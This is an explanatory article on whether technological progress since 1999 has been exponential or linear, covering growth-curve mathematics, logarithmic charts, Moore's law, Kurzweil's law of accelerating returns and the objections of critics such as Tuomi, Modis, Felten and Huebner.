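# Has technological progress been exponential or linear since 1999, and how can it be measured?

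## What do exponential and linear progress mean?

Technological progress is the improvement over time in what people can do with tools, machines and methods. Around 1999, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that the rate of technological progress was growing exponentially, a thesis he called the law of accelerating returns. Critics answered that the data showed irregular, steady or slowing change. This decades-long disagreement is partly about the facts, but much of it comes from the words "exponential" and "linear", which have exact meanings in mathematics and several loose ones elsewhere.

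The choice of curve matters most for forecasting, because two curves with similar values today can differ widely in the future. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimates the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task a system completes half the time, counted as the time skilled people need for the same work. The time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, a model from 2025. It doubled roughly every seven months, and if that continued, it would reach a month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A straight line through the GPT-2 and o3 results rises by about 18 minutes a year and would take more than five centuries to reach 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that a straight line fits their data badly, so the five centuries are not a forecast, but where the data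 are less clear, the choice of curve could change a forecast by that much.

### Four growth curves

In the formulas below, $y$ is some measure of technology, $y_0$ is its value at the start and $t$ is the number of years since then.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period:

$$y = y_0 + at$$

The percentage rate therefore falls as the total rises. A ten-point increase is a 10 percent gain when the total is 100 but a 5.6 percent gain when it is 180.

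Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period:

$$y = y_0(1+r)^t$$

Here the doubling time, $\ln 2/\ln(1+r)$, never changes. At 10 percent a year it is about 7.3 years. Nothing in the definition requires speed: a technology that improves by 1 percent a year is also growing exponentially, and needs about 70 years to double. (In everyday speech "exponential" often just means "very fast", which is a different claim.)

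Superexponential growth has a doubling time that itself shrinks. The simplest case is a hyperbola:

$$y = \frac{K}{t_c - t}$$

$K$ is a constant and $t_c$ is a date in the future. Each time the years remaining before $t_c$ halve, $y$ doubles, so the doublings come faster and faster until $y$ becomes infinite at $t_c$. No real quantity can become infinite, so growth must slow below the curve before then. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population and got a $t_c$ of 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the forecast was surprisingly accurate through the 1970s and 1980s, but population fell behind it from about 1993. It is also hard to estimate $t_c$ from data. *Think Fast* (2026), a paper on the time horizons of AI models that answer without writing out their reasoning, reports that small random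 changes to the sample moved the hyperbola's $t_c$ a great deal, while the exponential fit remained stable.

An S-curve starts almost exponentially, slows and levels off at a limit $L$:

$$y = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_m)}}$$

The number $k$ sets the steepness, and $t_m$ is the midpoint, where $y$ reaches half of $L$. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is too small to matter and the curve is almost exponential, so an early S-curve is hard to recognise. Kwa and colleagues considered an S-curve for their AI data but saw no sign of levelling off, and concluded that they had essentially no way to predict whether or when a plateau would come.

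A hypothetical index of technology that stands at 100 in 1999 reaches 190 in 2008 if it gains 10 points a year, and about 236 if it gains 10 percent a year. The table adds a hyperbola and an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000. All four curves pass through 110 in 2000.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2000 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
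| 2001 | 120 | 121 | 121 | 122 |
| 2004 | 150 | 161 | 159 | 183 |
| 2008 | 190 | 236 | 225 | 550 |
| 2029 | 400 | 1,745 | 731 | infinite in 2010 |

An observer in 2001 would have had almost no basis for telling the curves apart. By 2008 the hyperbola is recognizable, but the exponential and the S-curve are still only 11 points apart. They later differ by a factor of more than two.

### The same numbers on two kinds of chart

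On an ordinary chart, equal distances up the vertical axis are equal amounts: the step from 0 to 2,500 is as tall as the step from 2,500 to 5,000. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances are equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. (Both examples come from Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*.)

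On an ordinary chart, the version of the index that gains 10 points a year is a straight line, and the version that gains 10 percent a year curves upward. On a logarithmic chart, the 10 percent version is straight and the 10-point version bends downward, because going from 180 to 190 is a smaller multiple than going from 100 to 110. The S-curve starts out nearly straight on the logarithmic chart and then flattens, while the hyperbola still curves upward. A logarithmic chart is therefore a quick visual test for exponential growth, and any bend in the line shows a change in the growth rate.

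A logarithmic vertical axis can make enormous growth look modest. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a chart of transistor counts from 1970 to 2020 whose vertical axis runs from 1,000 to 50 billion. The line looks like steady progress, even though the axis covers a 50-million-fold range. Ord also warns about charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis. If that axis shows cost, a straight line means that each equal gain requires multiplying spending by the same factor, so the progress is much less impressive than it looks.

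Logarithmic charts can mislead ordinary readers about amounts. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 Americans the same count of COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, then asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. Their regression implies that about 84 percent of those with the linear chart answered correctly, against about 41 percent of those with the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions for the following week. Sevi and colleagues found that the scale made no difference to support for lockdown among 2,500 Canadians, but they did not test comprehension. Romano's question is close to the one about technological progress, because it asks for an amount, while a logarithmic chart displays ratios.

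### The level of technology and its rate of improvement

"Progress is accelerating" can refer to at least two quantities, the yearly gain in points and the yearly gain in percent. In the exponential version of the index, the level rises from 100 to 236. The yearly gain grows from 10 points in the first year to about 21 in the ninth, but it is 10 percent every year. It is therefore correct to describe the same series as accelerating in points or as growing at a constant percentage rate.

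Kurzweil's thesis that the *rate* of progress grows exponentially can be read in two ways. If the rate is measured in points per year, ordinary exponential growth satisfies the thesis, but if it is a percentage, the thesis makes the much stronger claim that growth is faster than exponential.

The word "slowdown" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the index grows by 10 percent a year through 2008 and by 5 percent a year after that. The gain in 2009 is still nearly 12 points, more than the gain in 2000. The growth rate can therefore fall while the level keeps rising, and even while the yearly gains are larger than those of the early years.

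### Moore's law and the other yardsticks

The best-known example of exponential progress in technology concerns chips. A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit, and its most important components are transistors, which work as tiny switches. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) examined how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more parts, but with too many components, defects ruin too much of the output. The number that minimized the cost per component was about 50 in 1965. It had been roughly doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. His trend line went through only five data points, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the prediction.

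Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the growth into its sources. Since 1959 the largest chips had become about 20 times bigger in area, and finer lines had raised the density of components about 32 times, for a combined factor of 640. Annual doubling required a factor of about 65,000, and Moore attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". He thought this cleverness was nearly exhausted, with perhaps a factor of four still to come, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

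Both forms of Moore's law are exponential, but doubling every year means growth of 100 percent a year, while doubling every two years means about 41 percent. In *More on Moore's Law*, Alfred Brenner (2001) calculated that the versions in circulation imply growth over a decade by a factor of about 1,000 with a doubling time of 12 months, about 100 with 18 months and about 32 with 24 months. The quantity the law describes has also changed. According to Ilkka Tuomi in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Moore moved in 1975 from the cheapest chips to the most complex ones, and later writers applied the law to processor power and then to computing power at a fixed cost.

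That last version is an example of price-performance, which is how much of a useful function, such as computation, a fixed sum of money buys after inflation. For whole economies, the usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists often treat it as a measure of technology, though they calculate it as a remainder and do not observe it directly. AI researchers score and compare systems on capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A score that stops at 100 percent cannot grow exponentially for long, whereas a time horizon has no upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) shows how the same progress can look different on bounded and unbounded scales.

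### Three meanings of "linear"

In the strict sense, progress is linear if a measure rises by a constant amount each year, like the index that gains 10 points.

People also use "linear" to describe a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which represents steady exponential growth, not linear growth. Careful authors do this too, with good reason. Kwa and colleagues, for example, obtained their seven-month doubling time by linear regression, fitting a straight line to the *logarithm* of the time horizon. A reader who notices only the phrase "linear trend" will wrongly conclude that the time horizon grew by a constant amount each month.

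Technological change can feel equally large each year whether progress is linear or exponential. Someone who notices proportions might find growth of 10 percent a year steady, while someone who notices amounts would feel it speeding up. Psychologists have studied a related problem called exponential growth bias, which *Is my visualization better than yours?* describes as a systematic tendency to underestimate exponential growth and perceive it as linear. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that people underestimate it whether they are given numbers, graphs or descriptions without quantities, and that they are also overconfident. This research is mainly about interest rates and epidemics, so applying it to impressions of technology requires a little extrapolation. Still, it is a reason to give little weight to the impression that technology has advanced by the same amount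 every year.

Much of the dispute over Kurzweil's thesis mixes these meanings. Tuomi argued in 2002 that Moore's law had never accurately described the development of chips, and he used "exponential" in the strict sense of regular doubling. Kurzweil replied by comparing two computers. The one he had used at MIT in 1967 ran 250,000 instructions per second and cost several million dollars, while one he had recently bought ran a billion and cost $2,000. He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology "is flat (i.e., linear)". In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) reviewed the exchange and pointed out that Tuomi had never said the trends were linear. They thought Kurzweil was using "exponential" very loosely. His two machines show that price-performance improved by a factor of millions, but not that it had a constant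 doubling time, because any of the four curves can pass through two points.

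## What did Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns predict for the years after 1999?

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns predicted that the computing power a dollar buys would keep growing at least exponentially, and that the overall rate of technological progress would double every decade. He had a century of data on computing power per dollar, but nobody had a measure of the overall rate of progress. He set out the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), restated it in the essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001), and expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

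### Why progress should speed up

The theory starts from feedback, in which people use the tools of one generation to build the next. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), a short statement for the website Edge, gives the example of computer design. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004 they worked at computer workstations, and software filled in many details of the next machine.

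As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it. If that spending grows exponentially, the technology's growth rate rises too.

Kurzweil accepted that no single technique can improve forever. He called a basic approach to a problem a "paradigm" (shrinking the transistors on a flat chip is one) and held that each paradigm follows an S-curve. As a paradigm nears its limit, investors and researchers turn to alternatives, one of which is generally already in use in some niche. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still hold a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios. In Kurzweil's account, each new paradigm begins its own S-curve, and the successive curves together produce continuing exponential growth.

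Critics of such extrapolations often cited rabbits in Australia, which multiply until food and space run out. Kurzweil replied that technology draws on accumulated knowledge and human ingenuity, which do not run out in the same way. He thought the physical limits of matter and energy would not constrain progress before the next century.

Kurzweil applied the law to biological evolution too, and saw technology as a continuation of it. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), a symposium on the 1999 book, Edward Rothstein found this more startling than the chapters about thinking machines, because it made the speed of technological change independent of any particular technology. But feedback explains only why people will look for a successor to an exhausted paradigm, not why they should find one in time or why it should improve as fast as the old one did. For that, Kurzweil relied on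 the precedent that computing had already changed paradigms at least four times, which is decent evidence about computing but not much evidence about anything else.

The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, turns the argument into equations. Let $V$ be computing power per unit of cost and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

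$$V = c_1W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2V$$

Together these give $dW/dt = c_1c_2W$, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then added spending on computation, $N = c_3e^{c_4t}$, and let knowledge grow in proportion to $N$ times $V$:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_1c_2c_3e^{c_4t}\,W$$

The solution is a double exponential, an exponential whose growth rate also grows exponentially. It is superexponential, but unlike the hyperbola, it does not reach infinity in finite time.

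The simple model produces exponential growth because it assumes that knowledge, $W$, grows at a rate exactly proportional to itself. If the rate is instead proportional to $W^a$, an exponent above 1 makes $W$ infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil worked out that case but rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He did not work out the case of an exponent below 1, where each advance makes the next one relatively harder. With $a = 1/2$, knowledge eventually grows only as the square of time, and with $a = 0$ it grows linearly. Kurzweil called his own assumption conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects, and he may be right, but this does not follow from the algebra.

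### The 49 machines

For the 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted 49 famous calculators and computers by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The series begins with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census and runs through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, the fifth of these paradigms. Kurzweil preferred speed per dollar to transistor counts because it also reflects improvements in computer design, such as working on several instructions at once.

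Kurzweil plotted computing speed per dollar on a logarithmic chart and found that the points curved upward instead of forming the straight line he expected. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and he wrote that by 2001 it was doubling every year.

He also fitted a formula to the data, in which $S$ is calculations per second per $1,000 and $Y$ is the year:

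$$S = 10^{\,6.00\,\left(\frac{20.40}{6.00}\right)^{(Y-1900)/100}\;-\;11.00}$$

This curve rises a little more slowly than he described. Its doubling time is about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000, and does not fall to one year until about 2015. Between 1966 and 2000 it averages 18 months, the figure people often quote for Moore's law.

From 1999 to 2008, the formula implies that computing per dollar should grow about 220-fold, while doubling every year would make it grow 512-fold. In an undated column, *Turing's Prophecy*, Kurzweil wrote that the machines since 1890 form "an essentially straight line" on a logarithmic chart, with a doubling time of 18 months, which would give 64-fold growth over the same nine years. All three versions are far from linear, but the highest figure is eight times the lowest, so the choice of version matters when testing the prediction.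 In the 18-month version, the growth rate is also constant rather than accelerating.

The upward bend may be partly due to the choice of machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec had drawn a similar chart, on which earlier machines spread across a wide band but those of the 1990s cluster near the top. Moravec attributed this to stronger competition, which drove weak machines out of the market. In a mailing-list post, *Re: REVIEW: Kurzweil talk*, Hal (1999) pointed out that the loss of weak machines would by itself make growth seem to speed up. Hal thought that if the missing slow machines were put back, the data would fit slow growth before 1940, fast growth until 1960 and a slightly slower, constant rate since. The same worry applies to a chart of famous machines, since what makes a computer famous may change from one decade to the next. This casts doubt on the claim that the growth rate kept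 rising, but not on the basic finding of rapid growth over the century.

In his projection for 2000 onwards, Kurzweil assumed the kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he estimated to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculation, a gain equal to about six years of progress. Extending his chart with the ordinary speeds of later computers therefore does not quite test what he projected.

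With that assumption, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. These forecasts are about hardware, which Kurzweil wrote was necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. His dated forecasts of what computers would do also depend on software.

### The intuitive linear view

Kurzweil thought most forecasters went wrong by assuming that the current pace of change would continue, which he called the "intuitive linear" view. He contrasted this with the "historical exponential" view, in which the pace itself keeps rising. He attributed the error to the fact that a short enough piece of an exponential curve is nearly straight, so people who judge by recent experience see progress at a constant pace.

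One of his examples was the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes (connected computers) in two years during the 1980s. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and everyone noticed. The number of nodes quadrupled both times, but the second increase added a thousand times as many.

In Kurzweil's account of the Human Genome Project, researchers had collected only 1 percent of the genome halfway through the planned 15 years. At that pace they would have needed centuries. But the amount of data was doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1 percent into 128 percent, so the project was on schedule.

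These are good examples of a real mistake, but they concern quantities that were already known to be doubling, so they cannot show that technology in general behaves that way. If nine years of exponential progress feel linear, then people's experience of those years is not evidence for either linear or exponential progress.

Kurzweil also warned against recognizing an exponential trend but expecting far too much of it too soon, as investors did in the internet bubble of the late 1990s. He wrote that adoption of the internet continued smoothly through both boom and bust.

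### Twenty thousand years of progress

The law's best-known prediction is that progress in the twenty-first century will equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil derived it from his estimate that the overall rate of technical progress, which he called the "paradigm-shift rate", doubles every decade.

If the rate starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, it stands at $2^{t/10}$ after $t$ years. Adding up the progress made over $T$ years gives

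$$P(T) = \int_0^T 2^{t/10}\,dt = \frac{10}{\ln 2}\left(2^{T/10}-1\right)$$

This comes to about 14,800 years of progress over a century and 67 over the first 25 years, where Kurzweil said 100. Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade reproduces his figures, with the first decade counting as 20 years, the second as 40, the third as 80 and so on. This method overstates the total because the rate is lower until the decade ends. The table compares the two methods with his published figures.

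| Period | By the formula | Each decade at its closing rate | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | 14 | 20 | 25 in 2001, later 20 |
| 2000–2014 | 24 | 36 | 20 |
| 2000–2025 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| 2000–2100 | 14,800 | 20,460 | 20,000 |

The row for 2014 doesn't match the others. In the 2005 book and in The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), Kurzweil wrote that the world would make another 20 years of progress in 14 years, by 2014, and then another 20 in only seven. If the rate of progress doubled every decade, the first 20 would take about 12.5 years and the next 20 about 6.6. By his own closing-rate method, the first 20 would be complete in 2010.

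The sequence of fourteen and seven years can also be misread as one that keeps halving. The historian Michael Bess reads it this way in *Appendix L* to a book on the human future, and objects that the reasoning soon becomes absurd. The periods would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But growth that becomes infinite at a finite date is hyperbolic, not exponential. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the third and fourth blocks of 20 years' worth of progress take about 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the blocks never converge on a single date.

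These errors don't undermine the overall prediction, since 14,800 years of progress in a century would be almost as astonishing as 20,000, but they do affect nearer dates. When a Nobel laureate said at a debate that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they would take that long at the current rate of progress, but concluded that acceleration would shorten the wait to 25 calendar years. The formula gives 30 years.

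Kurzweil's formula gives 12.5 years of progress between 1999 and 2008, compared with nine if the 1999 rate had continued. The difference is surprisingly small, and an observer in 2008 would have needed a fairly precise measure of overall progress to detect it. No such measure existed.

Kurzweil's evidence was a set of long-run comparisons. He noted that early technologies such as stone tools and the wheel took tens of thousands of years to develop and spread, the printing press about a century, and mobile phones and the World Wide Web only a few years. He also charted milestones from the origin of life to the web, plotting how long ago each happened against the time until the next one. With both axes logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line, so the gaps between milestones shrank toward the present. To answer the suspicion that he had picked convenient events, he combined fifteen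 lists from different sources and found the same pattern.

The lists could still share a bias, because people remember recent events in more detail. The chart is also far too coarse to test the law's prediction that the rate of progress in 2008 would be 1.9 times that of 1999. Its last gap, from the personal computer to the web, is fourteen years long, so a nine-year period might contain one milestone or none, and neither result could show whether the rate had risen by that much.

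### Running the curve backwards

In the October 2002 blog post *Ray Kurzweil*, Shelton (2002) compared the arrival of the web in the previous decade with that of the personal computer in the decade before that. The web seemed to have changed the world much more, so Shelton's gut feeling was that Kurzweil was roughly right.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, found Kurzweil's prediction of 20,000 years of progress in a century plausible until he did the arithmetic. His reply, Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, shows that the prediction implies growth of about 7 percent a year, or a doubling every ten years. In any exponential series, the latest doubling adds as much as everything before it, so the decade from 1992 to 2002 would have brought as much progress as all of human history from a million years before Christ to 1992. Felten thought this could not be right under any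 reasonable definition of progress.

The comparison with the past million years is a little unfair to Kurzweil, who held that the doubling time had itself been shrinking, so the distant past would count for more than constant 7 percent growth allows. But the objection also applies to the twentieth century alone. Kurzweil wrote that the whole century's progress equalled only 20 years at the rate of 2000, and a doubling every decade makes progress in the 1990s equal to that of the previous ninety years combined. Those ninety years included the aeroplane, antibiotics and the spread of electricity to most homes in rich countries. The result is easy to accept if progress means computing power per dollar, because the latest doubling there does add more than all the earlier ones combined. Felten was unsure what Kurzweil meant by progress but assumed it had something to do with human knowledge, understanding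 or well-being, and on those measures the result looks wildly wrong.

An earlier post used the same approach to examine what a "year of progress" amounts to. Fehlinger (2000), in *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, fitted an exponential to the 20,000 years and got a doubling time of about 9.6 years. On that curve, the forty years after 2000 bring 237 years of progress at the 2000 rate, but people had also just lived through 237 years of progress at the 1960 rate in the forty years before 2000. Fehlinger cites a novel Robert Heinlein wrote in 1956, which has household robots in 1970. By 2000 the world had made some 350 years of progress at the 1956 rate, and the robots had still not arrived. This does not refute the exponential, but it suggests that counting years of progress does little to predict which inventions will arrive, or when.

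### How far the law extends

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the law applied to all of technology, but that people could measure it with "remarkable precision" in information-based technologies. He listed computer memory, communications, DNA sequencing and the shrinking size of electronic and mechanical devices.

He sometimes went well beyond that list. In a talk from about 2001, which his website reissued in *celebrating: 15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near*, he treated human longevity as another exponential trend. He expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. He also thought that by 2030 knowledge would account for practically all the value of products and services, which would eventually make almost everything an information technology.

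By April 2008, Kurzweil was emphasizing information technology. In *Expect exponential progress*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, he compared the computer that all of MIT shared in 1965 with the one in a mobile phone and found that a dollar bought a billion times as much computation in the phone. He predicted another billionfold increase over the next 25 years, and repeated the prediction in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings. The first 30 had taken 43 years, or 17 months each, and the next 30 would have to take ten months each. His other statements support a smaller increase. Doubling every year for 25 years gives a factor of 34 million, and his own fitted formula gives about 110 million.

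The narrower framing makes the law easier to test, provided that the definition of "information technology" stays fixed. In the same article, however, Kurzweil declared nanotechnology an information technology and "therefore" subject to a doubling of capability about every year, and he included solar panels and fuel cells as applications of nanotechnology. He gave no rule for deciding what belongs in the category, so a defender could include only the fields that improve exponentially, and no evidence could count against the law. Even his solar example does not fit that rate well. He wrote that solar power was doubling every two years, not every year, and at that rate would meet all the world's energy needs within 20 years. He was also measuring the amount of power generated, which depends on how many panels people install as well as on how good the panels are.

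## What did the critics of accelerating progress dispute up to 2008?

None of Kurzweil's best-known critics argued that technology grows linearly. Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher on innovation, found that computing had improved quickly but irregularly. Two physicists, Theodore Modis and Jonathan Huebner, and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that progress was slowing or was about to slow. (An explicit case for linear growth came later, from work on productivity.)

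### Irregular doubling at Intel

Tuomi tested the popular version of Moore's law, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months, against two Intel processors. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months would have produced almost 1.5 billion by 2000, about 35 times too many. Doubling every two years would have produced about 52 million, which is much closer.

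He then plotted Intel's processors from 1971 to the late 1990s and fitted a separate exponential to each of three periods. The table converts his doubling times into growth rates.

| Intel processors | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decade, from 1971 | 22 months | 46% | 44-fold |
| 80386 and 80486 families | 33 months | 29% | 12-fold |
| Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II | 54 months | 17% | 5-fold |
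| Popular version of Moore's law | 18 months | 59% | 102-fold |

These trends slow down, but they are far from linear. If transistor counts had risen in a straight line from 2,250 to 42 million, they would have grown by about 1.4 million a year. A chip from the end of 1992 would then have had about 30 million transistors, but Intel's 80486 SL, from that time, had 1.4 million.

Tuomi's three doubling times are also hard to reconcile with the end points. Growth from 2,250 to 42 million transistors in 29 years means an average doubling time of 24.5 months, but two of the three trends are much slower than that. A late surge in on-chip memory partly explains the difference. A Celeron processor of June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, while a version from a few months later had 19 million because Intel had moved extra memory onto the same piece of silicon.

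Tuomi's method probably lengthened the doubling times too. He included every processor on Intel's list, and Intel kept releasing variants of existing designs (the Pentium II came in 18 versions), which flatten the trend when they come late and have unchanged transistor counts. For the middle period, he reports a rise from 275,000 transistors in 1988 to 1.4 million at the end of 1992. Those two points alone give a doubling time of roughly two years, not 33 months.

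Tuomi pointed out that most charts of Moore's law do not explain how they date each chip. Memory chips that held 16 kilobits were available in 1976, but the volume shipped suggests that they were cheapest to make around 1983. If the number of components doubles every two years, a seven-year shift changes the expected number 11-fold. Someone who can choose the dates freely can therefore easily get a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

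He found a similar problem in Moore's own 1975 review. Moore had confirmed his forecast of 65,000 components with a 16,384-bit memory chip. He plotted the chip at about 32,000 components on his chart but used 64,000 in his calculation. With the lower number, the part of the growth that Moore credited to "cleverness" shrinks from a factor of 100 to 50.

### Tuomi's price data and Kurzweil's reply

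Kurzweil cared more about price-performance than about transistor counts, and Tuomi's evidence on price-performance is more favorable to him. Economists adjust computer prices for quality by estimating how much buyers pay for features such as speed and memory. From the studies available around 1990, Tuomi concluded that adjusted prices had fallen by 20 to 30 percent a year, which he converted into a halving of prices every 45 or 32 months.

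Tuomi converts annual price declines into halving times incorrectly. A price that falls by 20 percent a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30 percent a year halves in 23. His figures are the doubling times for growth of 20 or 30 percent a year. His conclusion that prices did not halve every 18 months still holds, but by a smaller margin.

For later years he cited work by the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues on desktop computers. Adjusted prices fell by 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989 (halving every 42 months), 34 percent from 1989 to 1994 (every 20 months) and 41 percent from 1994 to 1999 (every 16 months). This looks like the acceleration Kurzweil described, and by the late 1990s prices were falling even faster than in the popular version of Moore's law. But another economist, Ariel Pakes, estimated that prices fell by only 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, halving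 about every 45 months. Tuomi thought the methods behind such estimates had fundamental problems, and the wide gap between these two lends his view some support.

In his 2003 reply, Kurzweil compared two computers to argue that improvement had been rapid, which Tuomi had never denied. Tuomi wrote back, and Muehlhauser and Rieber thought his answer made it clearer that the two men were using "exponential" in different senses. In August 2003, Emerson announced a debate at Stanford between Kurzweil, Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton on whether acceleration was a hidden law of nature (*Technological Acceleration*, 2003).

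Tuomi had the stronger argument on whether the doubling time was constant. The semiconductor industry did not expect doubling every 18 months either. Brenner cited its road map, which projected that the number of transistors on a microprocessor would grow about 24-fold between 1999 and 2009. That is a doubling every 2.2 years, although Brenner put it at about 2.5. Irregular growth weakens Kurzweil's wider thesis less, because a slower doubling time mostly delays the dates he predicted. Over nine years, doubling every 18 months gives a factor of 64, while doubling every two years gives a factor of 23.

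### S-curves and lists of milestones

Theodore Modis, a business forecaster who trained as a particle physicist, argued that growth in nature always meets a limit and follows an S-curve, so an apparent exponential is only the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil agreed that individual technologies follow S-curves, but in a 2001 reply to another critic on the website Edge, he repeated his argument that successive S-curves add up to exponential growth.

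Whether a chain of S-curves produces exponential growth depends on how much each new curve adds and how soon it arrives. Suppose each new technology arrives ten years after the last and has a ceiling ten times as high. The combined curve then grows tenfold per decade, doubling about every three years, for as long as the pattern lasts. If the ceilings instead rise by a factor of 10, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, the combined curve flattens into one large S-curve. Kurzweil and Modis could therefore agree that each technology follows an S-curve and still disagree about whether overall progress is exponential.

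Modis tried to settle the question with data. For a 2002 article, "Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change", he collected thirteen lists of the great turning points since the Big Bang and used the gaps between them to measure how fast complexity was growing. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve, and preferred the S-curve. Its midpoint fell at about the present, so the rate of change in people's lives had reached its maximum and would now decline. (It also followed that the universe was about halfway through its lifetime, which is a lot to conclude from thirteen lists.)

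A midpoint at the end of the data is weak evidence of a slowdown because it depends heavily on the last few milestones, which historians have had the least time to judge.

Kurzweil used Modis's compilation in his 2005 book. In a 2006 review of the book, "The Singularity Myth", Modis objected that such lists are subjective, since somebody has to decide what counts as a milestone and how important it is. He was right, but the objection weakens his own forecast about as much as Kurzweil's. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had raised a similar doubt in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), where he questioned whether the exponential trends could predict anything or merely connected arbitrarily chosen points. He did not believe that fundamental intellectual achievement was inexorably speeding up. In his reply on Edge, Kurzweil denied having chosen points to fit his curve.

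Even with perfectly chosen milestones, the straight line on Kurzweil's chart would have an odd property. If its slope is one, the gap after each milestone is a fixed fraction of the time that separates the milestone from the present. The number of milestones per year is then

$$\frac{K}{t_c - t}$$

This is a hyperbola in which the rate of progress becomes infinite at $t_c$, the date the chart was drawn. A person in 1900 who also remembered recent events in more detail than older ones would have drawn the same line and found an infinite rate in 1900.

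The writer Kevin Kelly criticized the chart in a 2006 essay, "The Singularity Is Always Near". In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) answered that nobody should extrapolate the chart. He also compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past, and said he had never meant it as a point of infinity. The answer is reasonable, but if the line cannot be extended beyond the date it was drawn, the chart provides little support for a forecast of the following century.

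### Innovations per head

In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, who worked at a US Navy weapons research centre in California, published "A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation", which measured innovation in two ways. First, he took about 7,200 events from a chronological reference book, *The History of Science and Technology*, and divided the number in each period by the world's population. This rate peaked in 1873 and by 2005 had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600. On his fitted curve, it would fall to the level of the Dark Ages in 2024. Second, he divided the number of patents granted to US residents by the US population and found a peak in 1915.

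Huebner compared technology to a tree. In his view, people had already discovered the trunk and main branches, such as the basic means of transport and energy generation, and only twigs remained.

Huebner divided the number of innovations by population, which measures how inventive the average person is rather than how fast technology improves. The world's population grew from about 1.4 billion in 1873 to 6.5 billion in 2005. If the number of major innovations per year had stayed constant over that period, the stock of innovations would have grown linearly, but Huebner's rate would have fallen by almost four-fifths. A rate of seven innovations per billion people per year gives about 45 a year in 2005 but only about four in 1600, when the population was some 550 million. Huebner's evidence for a decline is therefore compatible with a large increase in the yearly total.

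His result still matters for Kurzweil's theory. If more inventors with better tools produce fewer innovations each, then the feedback from old tools to new ones is weaker than Kurzweil assumed, or the remaining problems are harder.

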